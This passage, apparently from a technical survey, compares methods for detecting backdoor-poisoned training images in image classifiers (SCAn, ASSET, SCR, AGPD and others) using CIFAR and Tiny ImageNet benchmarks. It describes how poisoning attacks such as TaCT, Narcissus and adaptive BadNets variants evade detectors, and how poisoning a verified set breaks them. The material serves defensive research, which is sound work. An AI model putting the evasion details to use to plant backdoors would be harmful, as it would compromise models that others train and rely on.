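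Running DINOv2 over CIFAR-10 took about 8% as long as training the victim's model. The defender needs no verified samples but has to assume that the encoder groups images by their true classes. That assumption is safe for CIFAR-10, where a nearest-neighbour classifier on DINOv2's features is 96.3% accurate. It may not hold for medical scans or satellite images, which Dey and Islam didn't test.

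## What a small verified set adds, and how detectors fare in wider tests

Most of the detectors described so far don't use verified samples. SCAn, ASSET and SCR do, so their results give some idea of how much such samples help. A verified set also helps with the problem Khaddaj and colleagues describe, telling a trigger from an ordinary feature. If none of the verified cats wears a hat, a few hundred cats with hats in the untrusted data look much more suspicious.

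### SCAn: one group or two

In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue that earlier defences relied on the trigger dominating an image's features. Their attack, TaCT, avoids this dominance with a trigger that works only on images from chosen classes, which brings the poisoned features closer to ordinary ones.

Their detector, SCAn, treats the features of each sample as the sum of a class part and a variation part. The class part is the same for every clean sample in a class. The variation part covers factors such as lighting and pose, and SCAn assumes it has the same covariance S in every class. The defender can therefore estimate S from verified samples and apply it to classes that may contain poison.

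SCAn then fits two models to each class. In one, all the samples share a mean μ. In the other, they form two groups with separate means. BackdoorBench's *detection pretrain.scan*, a public implementation, finishes with a likelihood ratio test between the two. Because both models use the same S, most terms cancel and the test statistic is

J = Σᵢ [(hᵢ − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(hᵢ − μ) − (hᵢ − mᵢ)ᵀS⁻¹(hᵢ − mᵢ)],

where hᵢ is the feature vector of sample i and mᵢ is the mean of its group. J is large when the samples lie much closer to their group's mean than to the class mean. S⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which clean samples vary a lot. SPECTRE's whitening has the same purpose, but it has to estimate the covariance from contaminated data.

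Splitting a clean class in two also makes J positive, so SCAn flags classes whose J is unusually high compared with the others. Detection therefore depends on the amount of poison. As with k-means, separating n₁ poisoned from n₂ clean samples gives a gain of n₁n₂D²/(n₁ + n₂), where the distance D is now measured using S⁻¹. With 5,000 clean images, J is 455D² for 500 poisoned images and 1,667D² for 2,500.

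Yang and colleagues gave SCAn 30 verified images per class and tested it on 30 combinations of dataset and attack. It identified the poisoned class in 17 of them, and in those 17 it found at least 90% of the poisoned images with almost no false alarms. On CIFAR-10, it identified the poisoned class in all four attacks that poisoned 5% of the dataset, but in only one of the eight that poisoned 1% or 2%.

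SCAn failed against TaCT, the attack it was designed for, on all three datasets at poisoning rates between 0.2% and 2%. In *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of the dataset, and SCAn found every TaCT image on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet with only 10 verified images per class. The tests where SCAn failed used a larger verified set, so their lower poisoning rates are the more likely cause.

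### ASSET: pushing verified and suspect images apart

*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network to respond in opposite ways to verified and suspect images. The verified set has 1,000 images, equal to 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and they don't need labels.

The detector network minimises the variance of its logits on verified images:

V(x) = (1/k) Σ_c (f_c(x) − average logit)²,

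where f_c is the logit of class c and k is the number of classes. Logits of 2, 2 and 2 have a variance of 0, while 6, 0 and 0 have a variance of 8. The network also maximises a loss on the untrusted data. For clean images the two goals roughly cancel out, because the verified images come from the same distribution. Nothing in the verified set offsets the second goal for poisoned images, so their loss rises.

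This simple version works poorly when poison is rare, because most of each untrusted batch is clean. It also works poorly when the trigger takes many epochs to learn, since a large network can memorise which images belong to which set. ASSET therefore filters each batch first:

1. Train an ordinary model on the untrusted data to supply features.
2. Draw one batch of verified images and one of untrusted images, and take a step that reduces V on the verified batch.
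3. Train a small two-layer network on the features to output 0 for verified images and 1 for untrusted ones. Keep the untrusted images that stand out most.
4. Take a step that increases the detector's loss on those images alone. With labelled data this is the usual classification loss, and otherwise it is V.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then score every training image by its final loss.

With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by a BadNets patch, the filter in step 3 raised the true positive rate from 39.0% to 99.5%.

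To set the threshold, ASSET drops the half of the training set with the highest losses and fits a normal distribution to the rest. It flags images whose losses have a density below 10⁻⁶ under that distribution. The defender doesn't have to estimate the poisoning rate, but the rule assumes that at most half of the dataset is poisoned.

Against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, ASSET had an average true positive rate of 95.8% and an average false positive rate of 1.5%. It did worst on WaNet, with rates of 90.7% and 8.1%. After retraining, the attack success rate averaged 2.7%. Scoring the dataset took 30 minutes on one GPU, the same time as training the first model. Spectral Signatures took about one minute for the same step.

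An attacker with full knowledge of the defence, including the verified images, can evade detection more often. When Pan and colleagues altered the BadNets images to lower the images' loss, the true positive rate fell to 60.6% and the attack still worked 58.3% of the time after cleaning. The alteration barely helped when the defender used a different network from the one the attacker had assumed.

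### SCR: rebuilding each sample from clean ones

SCR uses 30 verified, labelled images per class. For Tiny ImageNet, that is 6,000 images, or 6% of the training set. SCR estimates how much of each sample's features a mixture of clean images could explain, then examines the remainder.

For a sample with features h and verified images of the same class with features h₁ to h₃₀, SCR finds the weights that minimise

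‖h − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖α‖²,

where the weights αⱼ can't be negative and must sum to 1. The residual is r = h − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ.

Suppose a class has two verified images, at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and ignore the λ term. A clean sample at (1, 0) lies between them, so its residual is zero. The best reconstruction of a poisoned sample at (3, 2) is (3, 0), which leaves a residual of (0, 2). Subtracting the average of the verified images, (2, 0), would give (−1, 0) and (1, 2), leaving ordinary variation mixed in with the trigger's effect.

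A large residual can also mean that the 30 images don't cover some harmless variation. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many samples share. In each class, it models the residuals as a mixture of two normal distributions, one centred on zero and one centred on an unknown shift u. It compares the length of u across classes and flags any class where it exceeds the median by more than ten times the median absolute deviation. Within that class, each sample's score is the length of its residual in the direction of u.

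SCR also uses the verified images to set its threshold. It reconstructs each image from the other 29, scores the residuals and places the threshold about 2.5 standard deviations above their mean, which should flag 1% of clean samples in the class.

Yang and colleagues tested SCR against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine of them on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The average true positive rates on the three datasets were 99.7%, 99.9% and 99.8%, respectively, and the average false positive rates were 2.0%, 0.4% and 0.2%. SCR found at least 98.2% of the poisoned samples in every test and flagged nothing on the three clean datasets.

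The false positive rates look worse inside the target class. In a case study, only the attacked class passed the screen. If that is typical, all the false positives fall in that class, and a rate of 2.0% on CIFAR-10 would mean about 970 false alarms among its roughly 5,000 clean images. That is about a fifth of them, while the threshold is supposed to flag only 1%. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the share would be over 40%.

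A similar excess appeared in an experiment without the class screen, where SCR wrongly flagged 47% to 63% of all clean images. Yang and colleagues explain that SCR fits the direction u to the training samples, so it can pick up chance patterns that the verified images don't share. The low overall false-alarm rates therefore depend mostly on the class screen, which assumes a single target class. An all-to-all attack would probably defeat the screen, because no class would stand out.

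### Poison in the verified set

All three methods assume that the verified set is clean. Pan and colleagues tested ASSET with a verified set that wasn't clean, applying the BadNets patch to 5% of CIFAR-10.

| Poisoned images among the 1,000 verified ones | True positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% |
| 1 | 85.4% |
| 5 | 78.7% |
| 10 | 0.2% |

Ten poisoned images make up 1% of the verified set, a much smaller share than in the training data. They probably do so much damage because ASSET trains the detector to keep its logits flat on everything in the verified set. If a trigger is easy to learn, a few examples there are enough to cancel the effect of the suspect batch.

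The number of verified images matters far less. With only ten, ASSET still found 98.2% of the poisoned images. A defender who can check only a few images carefully is therefore better off using those than a thousand that nobody has examined closely.

The source of the verified images matters too. ASSET found 98.6% of the poisoned images in CIFAR-10 when the verified images came from CIFAR-100, and 87.3% when they came from STL-10, another set of everyday photographs. When the verified images were traffic signs, it found none of the poisoned images and flagged every clean one.

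Other defences have the same weakness. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier study, Meta-Sift, in which five defences failed when less than 1% of their verified images were poisoned. One did worse than chance with a single poisoned image in 100. In the same study, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct, so checking images by eye may fail against clean-label attacks.

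SAGE, a method from Han and colleagues, instead uses 22 verified images, two of them known to be poisoned. It cut the success rates of four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 from 90–94% to 13–46%.

The main SCR experiments don't include a contaminated verified set. SCR could be very sensitive to one, since a single verified target-class image containing the trigger might let the reconstruction account for the trigger. The residuals of the poisoned samples would then shrink, and the class might never pass the screen.

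### Seven detectors with the same verified images

The comparison in the SCR paper helps separate the value of verified data from the value of the method. Seven of the nine detectors received 30 verified images per class. Beatrix looks for unusual correlations between activations, and SAM-Beatrix adds a form of training that strengthens the backdoor's traces. PSBD measures how randomly switching off some of the network's units shifts its predictions. AGPD, from Yuan and colleagues, compares gradient directions.

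| Detector | Information beyond the dataset | True positive rate, CIFAR-10 | True positive rate, CIFAR-100 | True positive rate, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | Verified images | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| SAM-Beatrix | Verified images | 83.2% | 68.8% | 77.8% |
| Beatrix | Verified images | 81.2% | 37.4% | 53.7% |
| Confusion Training | Verified images | 80.3% | 62.0% | 87.0% |
| PSBD | Verified images | 74.1% | 54.8% | 53.0% |
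| AGPD | Verified images | 71.2% | 43.3% | 63.9% |
| SCAn | Verified images | 40.0% | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| SPECTRE | Target class and number of poisoned images | 86.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
| FLARE | None | 41.3% | 52.7% | 33.3% |

Verified images don't guarantee good detection. Detectors given the same 30 verified images per class had average detection rates on CIFAR-10 ranging from 40.0% to 99.7%. SPECTRE came second on CIFAR-10 without any verified images, but it was given the target class and the amount of poison, which is a large advantage.

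SCR's lead must therefore come largely from how it uses the images. When Yang and colleagues kept the verified set but subtracted the class average instead of an individual reconstruction, the true positive rate on Tiny ImageNet fell from 99.8% to 44.4%. When they scored samples by the size of the residual instead of its direction, the rate fell to 25.5%.

SCR and ASSET cannot run without verified data, so experiments can only partly show what it adds, by varying the amount. SCR did worse with very few images per class and stopped improving much at around 30, while ASSET hardly needed more than ten in total. SCALE-UP is one of the few detectors with results both with and without verified images, and adding them raised its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 by only half a percentage point.

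### Supervised, self-supervised and transfer learning

Pan and colleagues also compared ASSET with seven older detectors in three kinds of training. In ordinary supervised learning on CIFAR-10, the average true positive rates over seven attacks were 40.0% for STRIP, 48.9% for Activation Clustering, 51.9% for Spectral Signatures, 60.4% for ABL, 68.2% for SPECTRE, 70.4% for Beatrix and 83.5% for Confusion Training.

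None of the seven found more than 12% of the images poisoned by Narcissus, a clean-label attack that optimises its trigger to resemble the target class. ASSET found 92%. Pan and colleagues attribute the failure to the trigger's similarity to natural features, but much of it is probably explained by the small number of poisoned images, only 25. When Han and colleagues ran Narcissus with 500, three of the same detectors sharply reduced its success rate from 91.2%: Activation Clustering to 4.3%, Confusion Training to 9.9% and SPECTRE to 12.4%.

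In transfer learning, the defender fine-tunes a model already trained on other data on the untrusted dataset. The published averages for this setting are hard to compare with those for supervised learning, because the attacks and poisoning rates differ. Results for two triggers at a poisoning rate of 20% are easier to compare. The table shows their true positive rates on CIFAR-10. The rates for training from scratch were calculated from the number of poisoned images each detector missed.

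| Detector | BadNets, from scratch | BadNets, fine-tuning all layers | Blend, from scratch | Blend, fine-tuning only the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 89.1% | 21.6% | 96.9% | 0.6% |
| Spectral Signatures | 91.8% | 82.3% | 97.7% | 11.6% |
| SPECTRE | 98.3% | 85.1% | 99.7% | 68.5% |
| Beatrix | 98.9% | 64.4% | 99.7% | 13.1% |
| STRIP | 96.7% | 92.3% | 83.3% | 67.1% |
| Confusion Training | 99.8% | 94.6% | 63.4% | 0.0% |
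| ABL | 54.1% | 59.8% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| ASSET | 99.9% | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

The detectors that use the model's features lost the most performance when only the last layer was trained, which makes sense because the layers that produce the features never learned the trigger. ABL, which uses the loss, changed little. The fine-tuning sets were also much smaller than the full training set, which may explain part of the drop.

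The abstract of the *ASSET* paper reports a lead of 33.2 percentage points over the best older method in transfer learning. That figure seems to compare ASSET with Confusion Training. SPECTRE did better than Confusion Training on CIFAR-10, averaging 70.4% over four attacks against 97.2% for ASSET, so ASSET's lead over the best older method there is about 27 points.

In self-supervised learning, the model first learns features from images without labels, and the attacker poisons those images. STRIP and Confusion Training couldn't run without labels. Pan and colleagues adapted the other five, for example by having Activation Clustering treat the whole dataset as a single class. ASSET averaged 95.0% over three attacks, and the next best, Beatrix, averaged 25.7%.

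Two of those three attacks barely worked, even with half of the target class poisoned, so the model may have learned little for a detector to find. The third, CTRL, hides its trigger in the image's frequencies and succeeded 81.4% of the time. On that attack, ASSET found 97.4% of the poisoned samples, Beatrix 73.4%, Activation Clustering 36.8%, ABL 20.2%, and the two spectral methods about 1% or less. The comparison does not include CLIP, for which Huang, Erfani and colleagues designed local outlier detection.

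### AGPD and a second set of comparisons

AGPD uses the fact that a backdoored model has to map very different images, clean and poisoned, to the same class. The images' features may be close together, but the gradients that move them towards the class can still point in different directions. For each sample, AGPD calculates the gradient of the labelled class's logit with respect to a layer's activations and averages it over positions in the image.

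The method needs at least one verified image per class, and Yuan and colleagues used ten. Let aᵢ be the angle between the gradient of sample i and that of a verified image, and bᵢ its angle to the gradient furthest from the verified one. The spread of a class is

√[(1/n) Σᵢ (cos aᵢ − cos bᵢ)²].

This is 0 if all the gradients point the same way and 2 if they form two groups pointing in opposite directions. AGPD picks out classes with an unusually large spread, then repeatedly removes the samples whose gradients are furthest from the verified one. If no class stands out, as in an all-to-all attack, it uses a fixed limit of 0.3.

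With PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, AGPD detected an average of 96.7% of poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on Tiny ImageNet, with false positive rates below 0.2%. Dirty-label attacks poisoned 10% of the dataset, and clean-label attacks poisoned 5%.

These averages are far above the 71.2% and 63.9% that Yang and colleagues measured with three times as many verified images. On CIFAR-10, most of the gap comes from the choice of attacks. In Yang and colleagues' tests, AGPD found none of the poison in three clean-label attacks that Yuan and colleagues hadn't included in their main tests, and it averaged 94.9% on the other nine. On Tiny ImageNet, AGPD's detection of the Blend trigger fell from 100% in Yuan and colleagues' tests to zero in Yang and colleagues'. The later tests used a poisoning rate of 1% instead of 10% and a different network, so the cause is unclear.

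### The same trigger with different targets

The number of target classes can matter more than the trigger. Yuan and colleagues used the BadNets patch in three attacks on CIFAR-10, with the same network and verified set each time. The first attack gave every poisoned image the same label. The second poisoned images from five classes and relabeled each class as a different one of the other five. The third was an all-to-all attack.

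| Detector | One target class | Five target classes | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 0.0% | 97.5% | 28.8% |
| SCAn | 96.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| STRIP | 90.2% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| ABL | 89.7% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Cognitive Distillation | 78.0% | 47.4% | 67.2% |
| AGPD | 90.1% | 98.5% | 97.3% |

Activation Clustering did better with five target classes than with one, while SCAn did worse. With one target, about half of the target class was poisoned, which is above Activation Clustering's size limit. Spread over five classes, the same amount of poison made up only about a sixth of each. SCAn needs one class to differ from the rest, and with five targets no single class did. STRIP probably failed because the trigger no longer led to a fixed class, so blending in another picture could change the prediction.

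### Thresholds that decide the result

In the same study, Spectral Signatures had an average true positive rate of only 16.9% on CIFAR-10 and 15.3% on Tiny ImageNet when the network was VGG-19. But its false positive rate on Tiny ImageNet was only 0.04%, so almost every image it flagged was poisoned. The results are consistent with removing 15% of the target class and nothing else. That class contained so much poison that even a perfect ranking would have found only about 30% of it on CIFAR-10 and 16% on Tiny ImageNet. The method therefore found nearly as much poison as this quota allowed on Tiny ImageNet, and a larger quota would have caught much more.

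Cognitive Distillation had the opposite problem. It found an average of 76.8% of the poison on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18 but also flagged 32.2% of the clean images. With VGG-19 and the Blend trigger, it flagged 99.9% of both poisoned and clean images. When a threshold flags nearly every image, the result doesn't show whether poisoned images had smaller masks than clean ones. These figures therefore don't contradict the high AUROC values from the twelve-attack comparison, which cover all thresholds, but they show how hard it can be to choose a good threshold.

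ASSET fell furthest, from 95.8% in its own tests to 20.3% on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 34.6%. Yuan and colleagues suspect the change of network, which is plausible because ASSET's average true positive rate on Tiny ImageNet was 45.7% with PreAct-ResNet18 and 87.1% with VGG-19. The smaller verified set, 100 images instead of 1,000, is an unlikely cause because ASSET's developers had found that ten were enough. The higher poisoning rate is also an unlikely cause, because ASSET had worked at 20% and even 50%.

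SCAn's results also depended on the network architecture. With the same verified images and attacks, its average on CIFAR-10 was 72.8% with PreAct-ResNet18 and 52.8% with VGG-19, where it missed WaNet completely.

### What 183 papers leave out

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, most of them from nine leading conferences on AI and security. They found several common gaps:

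- **Datasets:** over 73% of the defences had tests on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.
- **Attacks:** the newest of the five most common test attacks dates from 2021. Clean-label attacks were rare.
- **Attackers who know the defence:** about 58% of the papers considered them.
- **Running time:** about 5% of the papers reported it.
- **Clean data:** most papers didn't discuss what the defence does when there is no attack.

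They then retested 16 defences with five attacks, four networks and three datasets, in more than 3,000 experiments that took over 170 days of computing. The defences include Spectral Signatures, SCALE-UP, ABL, Neural Cleanse, Incompatibility Clustering and Meta-Sift, which picks out a clean subset of the data. The other ten mostly inspect models, repair them or change how they train: Trap and Replace, Reback, PDB, CBD, NAD, Unicorn, AIBD, I-BAU, BAN and BadExpert.

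Results got much worse on harder data. On MNIST, NAD and PDB cut attack success rates to about 10–18% and kept accuracy between 92% and 99%. On ImageNet, NAD severely reduced accuracy and PDB failed completely. Only Meta-Sift did well there, with about 71% accuracy and an attack success rate below 1%. Yet on CIFAR-100, models were only 9% to 13% accurate after Meta-Sift, so image difficulty can't be the only factor.

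For detectors of poisoned samples, the meaning of a fixed poisoning rate also depends on the dataset. The table gives the average attack success rates remaining on CIFAR-100. The second column is calculated for a dirty-label attack with one target class of 500 clean images.

| Share of the dataset poisoned | Share of the target class poisoned | Attack success after Spectral Signatures | Attack success after SCALE-UP |
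|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 41.4% | 48.6% |
| 1% | 50% | 63.5% | 62.4% |
| 5% | 83% | 79.6% | 78.0% |
| 20% | 95% | 95.3% | 84.3% |

In three of the four rows, at least half of the class is poisoned, which the theory behind Spectral Signatures doesn't cover. On ImageNet, even at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, poisoned samples would make up more than 80% of the target class, so the method's failure there is weak evidence that it can't handle complex images. SCALE-UP doesn't compare samples within a class, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

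Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings. They acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are, although a real defender may also have to use the defaults. When they repeated one attack on CIFAR-100 ten times, the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences. Small differences between detectors in single runs, which are common in this literature, may therefore be noise.
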